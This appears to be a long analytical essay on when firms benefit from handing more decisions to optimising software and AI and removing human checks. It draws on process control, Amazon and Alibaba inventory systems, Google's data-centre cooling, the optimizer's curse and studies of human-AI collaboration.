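The textbook chapter *Model Predictive Control* (Seborg and colleagues, 2011) explains how this method works. At regular intervals, the controller takes the latest measurements and uses a model of the plant to predict how temperatures, pressures and other outputs will respond to changes in all the inputs it can adjust. It calculates a series of coordinated adjustments but makes only the first, then measures again and recalculates the series.

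Qin and Badgwell (2003), in *A survey of industrial model predictive control technology*, counted more than 4,600 applications by the end of 1999, over twice as many as in their survey five years earlier. Of the applications they could classify by industry, 67% were in refining. The counts came from vendors, who each decided what counted as one application. Applications ranged in size from a single variable to several hundred.

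In 1986, engineers at Shell reported good results on control problems with up to 12 outputs and 12 inputs. By the time of Qin and Badgwell's survey, the vendor AspenTech had a controller with 603 outputs and 283 inputs at an olefins plant, which makes raw materials for plastics. AspenTech preferred one large controller wherever possible, but other vendors preferred to divide a plant into meaningful parts. Qin and Badgwell describe the choice as controversial. Even a large controller usually had other optimisers above it. A typical plant recalculated its overall targets every day and those of each unit every hour, while the predictive controller made adjustments every minute.

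The profit came mostly from running closer to the plant's limits. Suppose a furnace makes more product when it is hotter but must not exceed 500 degrees. If its temperature drifts up to 10 degrees from its target, the operators must aim for 490. A controller that keeps it within 3 degrees lets them aim for 497. On one distillation column, an early system of this kind earned an extra $150,000 a year by increasing the flow of a lighter product.

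Having more inputs to adjust also led engineers to add goals. When a plant has more inputs than outputs to keep on target, the controller can use the spare inputs for another goal, such as moving the plant towards a more profitable operating point. The controller can't meet every goal when there are too few inputs, for example because a valve is already fully open.

Combining goals in a single objective meant giving every kind of error a weight for how much it mattered, and engineers struggled to find consistent weights for large problems. Several vendors replaced some of the weights with priorities. One system first brought the outputs as close as possible to their targets, then used any remaining freedom to improve the inputs. The program could coordinate hundreds of variables, but people still had to decide which limits it should give up first.

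A model that covers more variables helps only if it is accurate, and Seborg and colleagues warn that inaccurate predictions can make matters worse. Engineers usually build the model from tests in which they vary the inputs and record what happens, so it describes the effects of actions and not just past practice. They then check its predictions on the running plant before they let it control anything. But Qin and Badgwell caution that such a model can't be expected to predict well outside the range of the tests.

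### Amazon's purchasing

At Amazon, software took over one function after another. In 2012, senior leaders began asking whether people needed to do the vendor managers' work, according to TheWrap. Amazon had 20 million products to forecast, but standard methods worked for perhaps 1,000 that sold in large numbers and failed for those that sold only occasionally. Once the forecasts had improved and the project was called Hands off the Wheel, leaders set high targets for the share of retail employees' actions that software should handle entirely.

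Automation spread from forecasting and ordering to pricing and negotiation, and by about 2016 the online portal had replaced negotiations over short promotions, the Los Angeles Times reported. The push to automate also made managers reluctant to override the software, so a low number of overrides would be weak evidence that the software was usually right.

Better forecasts were one reason for the change, but Amazon would have had a reason to cut the cost of its buyers even if its forecasts had stopped improving. By 2015 its marketplace, where outside sellers choose their own prices and stock, was selling more than the retail team. The marketplace's operating margin was 10%, compared with 5% for retail. At annual sales meetings, 15 people in charge of a retail category would see one person from the marketplace team report faster growth.

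These accounts describe software making more kinds of decision, but they don't show that one program chose prices and quantities together. *Deep Inventory Management* (Madeka, Torkkola and colleagues, 2022), a paper by Amazon researchers, describes an ordering program that takes the selling price as an outside input, because competitors' price changes force a large retailer to follow.

Madeka and colleagues trained their program by replaying past sales so it could learn which orders would have made the most money. They then tested it for 26 weeks on 10,000 products, randomly assigning some to the new program and the rest to the ordering software already in use. Products under the new program had about 12% less stock, with no detectable change in revenue. Software placed the orders for both groups, so the test doesn't show how the new optimiser compares with human buyers.

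The replayed history was simplified so that each order arrived complete and on a single date. In practice, a supplier may split an order into several shipments or send 75 units when the retailer asked for 100. *Learning an Inventory Control Policy with General Inventory Arrival Dynamics* (Andaz, Eisenach and colleagues, 2024) added a model that predicts how much of each order will arrive each week. A program trained with this wider model learned to order more from suppliers who tend to deliver less than the full amount.

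In two further randomised tests, each lasting several months and covering thousands of products, the new program's reward (sales revenue minus the cost of stock) was 3.5% and 2.7% higher than the existing software's. The earlier program had produced no detectable change in reward. The three tests took place separately, so they don't prove that the delivery model made the difference, but simulations also suggested that it did. The new program's orders might have differed from anything in the historical data, which could have made the delivery forecasts less accurate, but Andaz and colleagues found almost no statistically significant difference in accuracy.

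This is good evidence that a model covering more variables can make an existing lever more valuable, but the program still controlled only the size of the order. A later study from Amazon, *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management* (Maggiar, Eisenach and colleagues, 2025), gave a program two levers. In one simulated problem it ordered from both a cheap, slow supplier and an expensive, fast one, and in another it decided both how much to buy and how much existing stock to remove. In every problem studied, the general method matched or beat established rules with very little tuning.

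The learned programs sometimes ordered more when they already had more stock, which is never the best policy in the problem they were solving. This happened with some unusual combinations of stock on the shelf and stock on the way that had rarely appeared in training. Each added variable creates more such combinations. Maggiar and colleagues therefore built known features of good ordering policies into the program.

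### Alibaba's single policy

DeepStock, the Alibaba system, also has some inventory theory built in. It calculates a target for the total stock of each product, including goods on order, and orders enough to reach it. If the target is 500 units and the company has 420 in the warehouse or on order, it orders 80. The target depends on recent sales and forecast demand. According to Xie and colleagues, this structure discourages obvious blunders, such as a large order for a product already overstocked.

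Alibaba's earlier learning system needed a separate model for each group of similar products because, for example, bestsellers have to stay in stock while slow sellers mustn't take up too much warehouse space. A dedicated team of scientists had to maintain these models, so Alibaba used simpler methods for much of its range. DeepStock covers every product with one model, so Alibaba can add a product without building or maintaining another model. The company aims to retrain DeepStock every month and a half.

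In July 2024, Alibaba tried DeepStock on 10% of its imported products. These products were out of stock 0.83 percentage points less often than the other 90%, and an average unit spent 9.53 fewer days in storage. But the pilot may overstate the benefit, because Alibaba chose products with serious inventory problems, and products that are doing unusually badly often improve without intervention.

A much larger rollout in April 2025 produced smaller gains. Alibaba compared the results with a simulation of what its old algorithms would have done that month. Storage time was about one day shorter for imported products and two days shorter for domestic ones, and stockouts were no more common. Xie and colleagues report that Alibaba estimated it had reduced its stock by 350 million yuan, assuming that it normally held 5 billion, and would save about 13.3 million yuan a year in capital costs.

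Staff enter goals for stockouts and storage time into Alibaba's operating software, which automatically converts them into the weights that DeepStock uses in training to balance the two. Staff can therefore easily change priorities across a million product-warehouse pairs, but a mistake in setting them can spread just as widely.

DeepStock is a single policy, but it bases each order on data about that product and doesn't weigh the order against those for other products. The newsstand with room for 200 journals needed that comparison, and Madeka and colleagues list such shared limits as a subject for future research. The retail cases mainly show another reason to expand an optimiser, which is that a company can spread the cost of one model over many decisions. The evidence that joint control itself is worthwhile comes mostly from process plants.

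### Why the best forecast is usually too high

The case for joint optimisation assumed that the forecasts were right. When they contain errors, an option can rank first because it is good or because its forecast is too high. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that the chosen option therefore does worse on average than forecast, even if the forecasts are right on average.

Suppose all the options are equally good and their forecast errors are independent and follow a bell curve. With three options, the highest forecast is on average 0.85 standard errors too high, where the standard error is the typical size of an error. With ten options it is about 1.5 standard errors too high, and with a hundred about 2.5. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) expresses this overstatement as the size of the errors multiplied by a factor that grows with the number of options.

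Giving software another decision multiplies its options. A shop choosing among ten prices has ten options, but if it also chooses among ten stock levels, it has a hundred. If the options are equally good and their estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of $1,000, the expected overstatement for the option that looks best rises from about $1,500 to $2,500. The problem is smaller when some options are much better than others. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected their simulated figures, but this result still held.

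Something similar happens in auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize's value. *Decision System Engineering* cites classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00, in which the average winning bid was $10.01. In other experiments, groups of three or four bidders made a profit, while groups of six or seven lost money.

If a hundred options really are equally good, a shop that chooses the one with the luckiest forecast will earn less than forecast but lose nothing by the choice. It can lose when it gives up something familiar for something uncertain. Suppose the shop now earns a reliable 10 and is considering ten untried combinations. Their true profits vary around an average of 9 with a standard deviation of 1, and the forecasts have a standard error of 2. The highest of the ten forecasts will be about 12.4 on average, but the combination with that forecast will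 earn only about 9.7 on average. An optimiser that chooses by forecast alone will nearly always switch, and the shop will usually be worse off.

### Correcting for optimism

Statisticians deal with this by *shrinkage*, which means moving each forecast towards the average before comparing them. *SAGE* (2026), a method for testing different versions of the instructions given to a language model, applies it to the winner of each round of tests. If y is the forecast, μ the average true value, τ the standard deviation of the true values and s the standard error, the adjusted forecast is

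μ + b(y − μ), where b = τ² / (τ² + s²).

The noisier a forecast is, the closer the adjustment moves it to the average. For the shop, μ is 9, τ is 1 and s is 2, so b is 0.2. A forecast of 12.4 becomes 9.7, and the shop is right to stay at 10. Only a forecast above 14 would justify a change.

If a better model cuts the standard error from 2 to 0.5, b rises to 0.8 and any forecast above 10.25 is enough to justify a change. The best of the ten forecasts is now about 10.7 on average, and the combination behind it earns about 10.4, more than the shop earns today. The ten extra options, which mostly led to mistakes with the poor model, are now worth having. The optimiser's curse therefore limits how many options a company should give a program with a given model, and better prediction raises that limit.

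Shrinkage requires estimates of μ and τ, which are difficult to make for combinations that nobody has tried. The right correction also depends on its purpose. *Valuing Winners* (2026) shows that the best way to estimate the chosen option's value can differ from the best way to minimise regret over the choice. Shrinkage also cannot repair a poor objective. *Decision System Engineering* notes a pattern in which choosing among more and more candidates by a stand-in score keeps raising the winner's score, while its true quality peaks and then falls.

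Companies can also restrict what the optimiser may do. All the predictive controllers that Qin and Badgwell surveyed let engineers set firm limits on how far and how fast each input may move, and many penalise large adjustments. Such limits prevent some of the worst mistakes but may also rule out the best option. A shop that let its software change either price or stock each week, but not both, would never have reached the combination that earns 14.

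Trials let a company discover such combinations at a limited cost. Suppose again that the low price and large stock are equally likely to earn 14 or 2 a week. A one-week trial costs the shop 2 on average, because the shop expects to earn 8 instead of 10. If the trial succeeds, the shop earns an extra 4 in every later week, and if it fails, the shop goes back to 10. On average, the trial therefore pays for itself if the shop will sell the product for more than two weeks.

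A company that runs many trials and adopts the most successful will still tend to overestimate its winners. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, address this problem at Meta, which runs many experiments on its products. They shrink each estimate by an amount that depends on the details of the experiment, and report less bias than with existing methods. Trials with shrinkage work well for a retailer, which makes the same kinds of decision every week and can survive a bad one. A chemical plant can experiment much less, since a single bad combination of settings could damage it.

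## Why human steps become the expensive part of the loop

Suppose a program takes nine minutes to prepare a purchase order and a buyer takes one minute to approve it. The approval makes up 10% of the total time. If a new program works ten times as fast, the order takes 1.9 minutes in total, and the approval makes up 53% of that.

The third premise is that human steps become the main source of delay and cost in most loops as the machine's part improves. For delay, this is close to arithmetic. For cost, it depends on how many decisions a firm makes, how reliable the machine is and how thinly people must spread their attention.

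### Amdahl's law

Gene Amdahl described the arithmetic in 1967 for computers that divide work among several processors, and *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies it to people who work with AI. If a share p of a job becomes N times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/N).

For the purchase order, p is 0.9 and N is 10, so the order takes 1.9 minutes instead of ten, which is 5.3 times faster. A second tenfold improvement in the program would only cut the time to 1.09 minutes, and no program could get it below one minute because the approval alone takes that long. Dropping the approval would now cut the time from 1.9 minutes to 0.9, whereas before the program improved it would have cut it from ten minutes to nine.

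The effect is stronger when the automated step takes a small share of the time to begin with. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) gives an example from chip design, where a tool that writes design code 20 times faster speeds up the whole project by a factor of only 1.235. The formula gives this result if writing the code took a fifth of the project's time.

Approvals can take a larger share of the time without costing more, though. A shop that places 40 orders a day pays for 40 minutes of approvals with either program, and would save the same 40 minutes by dropping them. The incentive to drop approvals grows if waiting costs money, or if the faster program leads the shop to place more orders. *The Novelty Bottleneck* discusses Amdahl's law alongside Gustafson's law of 1988, which concerns using extra machines to do more work in the same time, rather than the same work sooner.

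The calculation also assumes that the program waits while the buyer reads. If it starts on the next order immediately, the slow program finishes one every nine minutes and keeps the buyer busy for about seven minutes an hour. The fast program finishes one every 54 seconds, so the buyer does nothing but approve orders and the backlog still grows by six or seven an hour. This gives the shop a much better reason to ask whether the buyer needs to approve them.

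As *Between Spark and Silicon* points out, a faster tool may also save no time if it runs during the wait for a compulsory review and its output was ready before the review anyway. If the buyer approves orders only on Fridays, it makes no difference whether the program finishes on Tuesday or Thursday.

### What happened when code became cheap to write

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) compares more than 100,000 GitHub developers, matching those who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. Developers record small changes to a program as commits, which colleagues review before a new version, called a release, is published. Adopting every kind of AI tool, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, raised the number of commits by 180%, the number of projects a developer worked on by 50%, and the number of releases by only 30%.

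The economists estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the code coming into each stage and the human work done there. If it were zero, extra code would be useless without a matching increase in human work. At any value below 1, even unlimited code would raise output only up to a ceiling.

Slow human stages are one explanation for this pattern. Another may be that some of the extra commits were worth little, as the study could measure quality only indirectly. In four app marketplaces, the number of new apps generally rose, but people's total use of newly launched apps did not.

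Companies' own accounts suggest that review becomes the limiting step when AI speeds up coding. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) reports that the company's code output per engineer grew by 200% in a year, that review became a bottleneck, and that customers said many changes were skimmed rather than read closely. Anthropic later called this a textbook example of Amdahl's law, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Boonstra (2026), at Google Cloud, also describes work shifting from writing code to reviewing and integrating it in *When AI writes the code, who reviews it?*.

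By the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, estimated that this meant a researcher's total output had more than doubled. All of Kwa's models gave this result, assuming the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the estimate.

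A firm can look for savings at the human step where work is held up. Mert Demirer, quoted by MIT Sloan, advises companies to look at where people spend too much of their time and see how AI can help. A firm can also slow the machine down instead. *The Final Bottleneck* describes an open-source project, Pi, which automatically closes proposed changes unless they come from trusted people and sometimes takes a "vacation" from accepting them. This makes sense for a project that gains little from extra code.

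Many companies are choosing to automate the review as well. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders. About 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, and 47% said their organisations relied on AI agents to review code the same agents had written. A company that sells AI code review sponsored the survey.

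### Chains of AI steps

A firm can shorten the human step, which Amdahl's law treats as fixed, by rearranging the work so that people check it less often. For example, an analyst who asks an AI system to fetch data, analyse it and draft a report might read only the report. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, call such a run of steps an AI chain and work out when using one is worthwhile.

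In their model, each AI step i succeeds with probability qᵢ. A person gives the instructions and checks the output of the last step, which takes time t per attempt, and repeats the whole chain until it succeeds. The expected human time is

t / (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ).

Adding a step lowers the chance of success but doesn't add another check.

Suppose the analyst's three steps take 30, 10 and 30 minutes by hand. With AI, each attempt at a step or a chain of steps takes 10 minutes of human time. The table gives the expected human time in minutes for two sets of success rates.

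| Arrangement | Rates of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 | Rates of 0.6, 0.5, 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything by hand | 70 | 70 |
| AI for the outer steps, a person for the middle one | 32.2 | 43.3 |
| A chain of two steps, with the third checked separately | 25.0 | 50.0 |
| One chain of all three steps | 15.4 | 55.6 |

In the first case, the middle step on its own takes 10 minutes by hand and 12.5 with AI. But a person doing that step needs a correct result from the step before it, and the AI's work on the third step then needs its own check. Having the AI do all three steps in a chain avoids these interruptions and halves the total time. With the less reliable AI, the chain fails so often that it is faster to have a person do the middle step.

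If all three steps had the same success rate, the full chain would take the least time of any arrangement once that rate passed about 62%. Raising the rate by one percentage point saves about half a minute just below that threshold and about two minutes just above it, where the improvement makes the whole chain more reliable. Demirer and colleagues prove that such thresholds are a general feature of their model. A firm may therefore see little benefit from better AI for some time, then remove several human steps at once.

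A step can be worth automating even if AI does it poorly. In one of the economists' examples, AI succeeds at the middle step only 30% of the time. The chain still takes only 15.6 minutes, compared with 35.4 for the best use of people and AI on each step separately, because checking the final output takes just four minutes.

The order of the steps also matters. Another of the paper's examples has two steps that are fairly easy for AI and two that are hard. When the easy and hard steps alternate, people do all four and the work takes 28 minutes. When the two easy steps are consecutive, AI can do both with a single check, and the total falls to about 24 minutes.

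### Evidence that firms chain steps together

Demirer and colleagues looked for these patterns in two sources. One was O*NET, a database of the tasks in more than 850 American occupations. It does not record the order of the tasks, so the economists had a language model put them in order. The other was a collection of 525 groups of business activities that practitioners had listed in order. The economists used records of conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude to identify which tasks people were using AI for.

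Runs of consecutive AI tasks averaged 1.45 tasks in the occupations and 1.16 in the business processes. Both averages are higher than chance would produce, but they still mean that more than half of the runs were only one task long. After the economists allowed for differences between types of occupation or activity, a task in the occupations was 4 to 6 percentage points more likely to be an AI task if the task immediately before or after it was one, and the effect of tasks two places away disappeared.

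In the business processes, AI use was lower where the suitable steps were scattered, as the model predicts. The occupations showed no clear effect of scattering, perhaps because the language model's ordering was too rough.

The economists describe these results as associations, not causal effects. The results are also hard to read as evidence of delegation, because the data show which tasks people used AI for, but not whether anyone checked the result of one task before starting the next. Two neighbouring AI tasks might be a chain, or a person might have read the first result carefully before making a separate second request. The usage data also come from a 2025 study, so they miss most of the recent growth in agents that work for hours alone.

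### When the last check misses a failure

The formula for expected time assumes that the person at the end of the chain recognises every failure. If the analyst in the example with the more reliable AI catches only 80% of failures, 9.8% of the reports that pass will be wrong. The expected time falls from 15.4 minutes to 13.9, because the analyst accepts some bad reports instead of trying again. A poor check makes the chain look more efficient, so a firm that measures only time may remove too many human steps.

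Having a person do the middle step lowers the error rate. If both checks still catch 80% of errors and the person makes no mistakes, 4.3% of reports are wrong and each takes 31.7 minutes. Without the manual step, the chain saves 17.8 minutes a report but produces 5.5 more bad reports in every hundred. It is still the better choice unless a bad report takes more than about five hours to put right, which is probably not the case for a routine sales summary but probably is for a structural calculation.

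Some failures can't be seen in the final output. In a user study described in *From Review to Reuse* (2026), an agent asked to identify new customer reviews failed to compare them with the existing ones. Its output looked normal, but a diagram of its steps showed the missing link. Even with such diagrams, people judged wrongly in 8 of 23 sessions. The diagrams helped less when the mistake was in the content of a step rather than in how the steps fitted together.

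Other experiments found similar gaps. No participant in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) caught an error that required checking a claim against the evidence. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a better display helped people find errors faster and feel more confident, but did not make their final judgments meaningfully more accurate.

Errors can also accumulate. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) had 19 language models repeatedly edit documents from 52 professional fields. The best models at the time, since replaced by newer ones, corrupted about 25% of a document's content over 20 interactions. That averages little more than 1% per interaction, but the damage came from occasional severe errors.

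The formula also assumes that steps fail independently and that each retry is independent of earlier attempts. If the steps tend to fail on the same difficult cases, the chain succeeds more often than the product of the success rates suggests, which favours removing people. If AI can't do a particular case at all, retrying only wastes time or creates another chance for a wrong answer to go unnoticed.

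*Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) tested retries on 1,676 difficult financial questions, with one AI component answering and another checking. Extra rounds could leave errors in place even when the checker ended up confident. Releasing only answers that got a perfect score from the checker worked much better, and 1.48% of those answers were wrong over ten rounds. A firm can therefore use retries safely if it sends the cases that never pass to people.

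A long chain may also take longer to check. Demirer and colleagues leave this out of their main model but argue that chaining still saves time if the extra checking is less work than doing the added step separately. In the analyst's case, checking the whole chain once could take up to about 21 minutes, instead of 10, before keeping the person in the middle would save time.

### People who stop paying attention to good decisions

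A person's input may not be worth their time even when it would improve a decision. Agrawal and colleagues show this by extending their model of safe and risky actions. They suppose that a person can sometimes notice something the prediction doesn't cover, such as a hidden drawback of the risky action. But the more kinds of decision someone watches, the less likely they are to notice the hidden drawbacks in each.

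Suppose software places 100 large orders and 100 small ones each month, and ten in each group have a problem the software can't detect. Catching a problem saves $500 on a large order and $100 on a small one. A buyer who checks only the large orders catches 90% of their problems and saves $4,500, while one who checks both groups catches only 60% of the problems in each and saves $3,600.

The buyer should therefore ignore the small orders, even though watching them would improve them. Hiring a second buyer to handle them would save only $900 a month, far less than a salary.

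Agrawal and colleagues prove a general version of this as their Proposition 3. The person watches the decisions where human judgment could matter more than a certain cut-off and leaves the rest to the machine, including some that the person would make better. The economists say that the machine has "real authority" over the decisions left to it, although the person still has formal authority and could step in at any time.

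Better prediction can raise the cut-off for human attention, so that people watch fewer kinds of decision. It improves the unwatched decisions and can make careful attention to the most important ones more valuable. But this result depends on the payoffs, because better forecasts also lead to more risky actions, which makes it more useful to have someone who can spot a hidden downside. If this effect is strong enough, people may choose to watch more decisions.

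A more complex environment also raises the cut-off in the model. If high-stakes decisions become more common, people concentrate on them and leave more of the others to the machine. They may still intervene more often overall, because they spend their time on the decisions where intervention is most often useful.

Anthropic's Claude Code team has reorganised its work in a similar way. *Running an AI-native engineering org* (Fung, 2026) describes the old rule as "Humans review everything". Claude now checks style, finds bugs and adds tests, while people review what needs their expertise, such as legal risks and security-sensitive code. Fung expects the balance to keep changing as models improve. *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (InfoQ, 2026) reports that by October 2026 Claude was writing roughly 90% of the team's code, and that the team said nobody kept a complete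 mental model of it. One proposed change went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight, faster than any human reviewer could have worked.

The cut-off can also move for a reason that Agrawal and colleagues discuss but do not model. Each time a person overrules the machine, the machine gets another example to learn from. With enough examples, it may predict what the person would have done. The economists expect this to work poorly for rare events and where privacy limits the data. Employees may also sabotage the training if they think the machine will replace them.

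### Google's data-centre cooling

Google removed a human step of this kind from some of its data centres. Cooling a data centre involves pumps, chillers and cooling towers that affect one another and respond to the weather. In 2016 Google and its AI company DeepMind introduced a system that recommended settings to the operators, who decided whether to use them and made the changes.

*DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes how researchers trained neural networks on temperatures, power use, pump speeds and settings that thousands of sensors had already recorded. These networks predicted power usage effectiveness (PUE), the total energy a building uses divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. Other networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, so that the system could reject actions likely to break the site's operating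 limits.

The researchers then tested the recommendations at a working data centre by turning them on and off. This was a better test than checking the model's accuracy on old records, because it measured what happened when people acted on the predictions. The energy used for cooling fell by 40%, and the site reached its lowest power usage effectiveness (PUE) ever.

The operators learned from the system, for example that it was better to spread the cooling load over more equipment. But they told its developers that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, and asked whether they could get similar savings without doing it by hand. In August 2018, Gamble and Gao announced the resulting system, which controlled the cooling directly in several data centres, in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*.

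Every five minutes, the system reads thousands of sensors, predicts how different combinations of actions would affect energy use, and chooses the one that should use the least energy within the safety limits. That makes 288 decisions a day. If an operator needed two minutes to review and carry out each one, the work would take almost ten hours a day. The operators complained about this kind of effort, so the case supports the claim about human effort more directly than the claim about delay. It also shows that operators themselves may ask to be taken out of the loop.

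When Google took the operators out of the loop, it also confined the program to a narrower range of operation than it might have used, and accepted smaller energy savings as a result. The program discards actions in which it has low confidence and checks the rest against limits set by the operators. The data centre's local control system then checks them again. If something goes wrong, control passes smoothly to the rules that ran the plant before. Operators can also take over at any time.

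The company removed a human decision from each cycle but kept people in charge of the limits and the off switch. It planned to widen the range of permitted actions as the technology matured. A firm may have to restrict what an optimiser can do before it can safely delegate decisions to it, even if the firm plans to permit more actions and delegate more decisions later.

The system was 12% more efficient than the historical baseline when direct control began, and around 30% more efficient nine months later. Over about the same period, the number of training examples rose from roughly 12 million to more than 80 million. Gamble and Gao credit the extra data for the improvement, but their graph does not separate its effect from other influences, such as the season. One operator was impressed that the system had learned to use winter weather to produce colder water, which reduced the energy needed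 for cooling.

It is tempting to compare the 30% with the earlier 40% and conclude that removing the operators made the system worse. But the two figures measure different things:

| | Recommendations, 2016 | Direct control, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Energy used for cooling | Energy used per unit of cooling |
| Where | One working data centre | Several data centres |
| Comparison | Recommendations on or off | Historical performance before AI control |
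| Reported improvement | 40% | 12% at launch, about 30% after nine months |

The narrower limits on the later system could also explain part of the gap. A system that gives advice saves energy only when people follow it. If the two percentages were comparable, advice that saved 40% when followed would save less than a steady 30% if operators followed it less than three-quarters of the time. Neither announcement includes how often operators followed the advice.

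Google has since used the approach outside its own data centres. *Energy-Efficient Cooling* describes how Jerry Luo, Cosmin Paduraru and colleagues at Google and Trane Technologies trained a model to control the chiller plants that cool large commercial buildings. Data Centre Magazine (2026) reports that the original system is in use across Google's data centres worldwide, but cites the 2016 results as evidence.

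The magazine also reports a 15% improvement in overall PUE. Evans and Gao had reported a 15% cut in the *overhead*, the part of PUE above 1. For a site with a PUE of 1.10, that cut lowers it to 1.085. Cutting the whole figure by 15% would give 0.935, which is impossible because a building can't use less energy than the computers inside it. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) calls Google's 40% the industry's best-known benchmark and warns that figures for AI cooling savings may be a poor guide to what other operators could save.

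## Whether a human check still improves the decision

Having a buyer spend a minute approving each order may still be worth the delay, because catching one mistake can save enough money to cover hours of checking. But the buyer will also reject some orders that were right. According to the third premise, human steps account for more of the remaining error as machines improve. This is much less certain than the arithmetic of delay. Whether it holds depends on how often people are right when they disagree with the machine.

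### The break-even rule

A check is worth keeping if

(errors corrected × cost of each) − (good choices spoiled × cost of each) > cost of checking.

Suppose software drafts 1,000 orders a month. A buyer who reads them corrects 60% of the wrong ones, saving $200 each time, but also makes 2% of the right ones worse, losing $100 each time. Reading an order costs $2 of the buyer's time. The table shows what the check is worth when the software gets 50 orders wrong, and when a better model gets only 20 wrong. In the last column, the better software also flags 100 doubtful orders, which include 15 of its 20 mistakes, and the buyer reads only those.

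| | 50 wrong, buyer reads all | 20 wrong, buyer reads all | 20 wrong, buyer reads 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved by corrections | $6,000 | $2,400 | $1,800 |
| Lost on spoiled orders | $1,900 | $1,960 | $170 |
| Cost of the buyer's time | $2,000 | $2,000 | $200 |
| Net value of the check | $2,100 | −$1,560 | $1,430 |

The buyer checks orders as carefully as before, but the better model leaves fewer mistakes to find and slightly more good orders to spoil. With these figures, checking every order costs more than it saves once fewer than about 33 in 1,000 are wrong. Below about 16, the shop would be better off without the check even if the buyer worked for free. Checking only some orders can still be worthwhile then, if the software can identify the doubtful ones.

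### Which kind of judgment gains in value

The buyer's skills stay the same in this example, but better prediction changes which of them are useful. Agrawal and colleagues show this with a choice between a safe action and a risky one. A person may notice a hidden opportunity, which makes the risky action more valuable in good conditions, or a hidden drawback, which makes it less valuable.

In the earlier example, the safe action yields 60 and the risky one yields 100 or 0. Suppose an opportunity raises the 100 to 150 and a cost lowers it to 50. Someone with no forecast chooses the safe action. If they spot an opportunity, they switch to the risky action, which now yields 150 or 0 and averages 75, 15 more than the safe action. Spotting a cost doesn't change their decision, because they would have chosen the safe action anyway.

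When a perfect forecast shows that conditions are good, the person takes the risk with or without the opportunity, so spotting the opportunity no longer changes the decision. Spotting a cost now does, because the risky action would yield only 50 and switching to the safe one gains 10.

If the system reveals the conditions with probability e, spotting an opportunity is worth 15(1 − e) on average and spotting a cost is worth 5e. Raising e from 0.4 to 0.8 cuts the value of spotting an opportunity from 9 to 3 and raises the value of spotting a cost from 2 to 4. This is the economists' Proposition 1, that better prediction substitutes for judgment about hidden opportunities and complements judgment about hidden costs. As forecasts improve, a buyer with a talent for spotting unlikely bestsellers becomes less useful, while one who hears early that a toy has a safety problem and can veto the order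 becomes more useful.

The gain does not always make up for the loss. Agrawal and colleagues show that someone who is equally good at spotting both, and meets both equally often, becomes more valuable overall only if the possible loss from taking the risk is more than twice the possible gain. In this example the loss is 60 and the gain is 40, so that person becomes less valuable.

They also find that, for some payoffs, a developer who can rely on people to catch hidden costs should build a system that makes forecasts more often and gets more of them wrong. A firm that later removed those people would be left with a system designed for human checking.

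### Experiments with people and AI together

The model assumes that human judgment, when it operates, is correct. Experiments can test what people add. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reported differences as Hedges' g, which is in units of standard deviation, a measure of how widely results vary. On average, the combinations scored 0.64 higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than whichever of people or AI did better alone.

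The result depended on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, adding the AI produced a gain of 0.46 over people alone, but when the AI was better, adding people produced a loss of 0.54 compared with the AI alone. One set of experiments in the review used the same set-up for different tasks. In judging whether hotel reviews were fake, the AI was right 73% of the time, compared with 55% for people alone and 69% for people with the AI's advice. In identifying birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with advice.

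Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the machine. If so, a model becomes harder for its users to correct once it is better than they are at the task, which supports the third premise. But in over 95% of the systems studied, a person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision, and there are other ways to divide the work. The losses also occurred only when the task was to choose between fixed options. For tasks such as writing or making images, people and AI together did slightly better than either alone, although that gain could have been due to chance.

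Newer studies with better models have also found that people using a model do worse than the model alone. In a trial that Sánchez (2026) reviews in *Augmentation or erosion?*, 50 doctors worked through difficult written cases. The median score was 76% for doctors with access to GPT-4, 74% for those without it, and 92% for GPT-4 alone. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) reports that people who saw the predictions of a lie-detection model with 90% accuracy were only 76% accurate themselves, because they overruled the model when it was right.

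Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried sending each question to either a person or an AI, depending on how confident each was. They recruited more than 420 people online and used GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025. The AI alone answered 68.9% of the questions correctly, and the best method of dividing the questions raised this to 69.3%. People were right where the AI was wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so a perfect division would have reached about 78%. The AI was about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones, which made it hard to identify the questions that people should answer instead.

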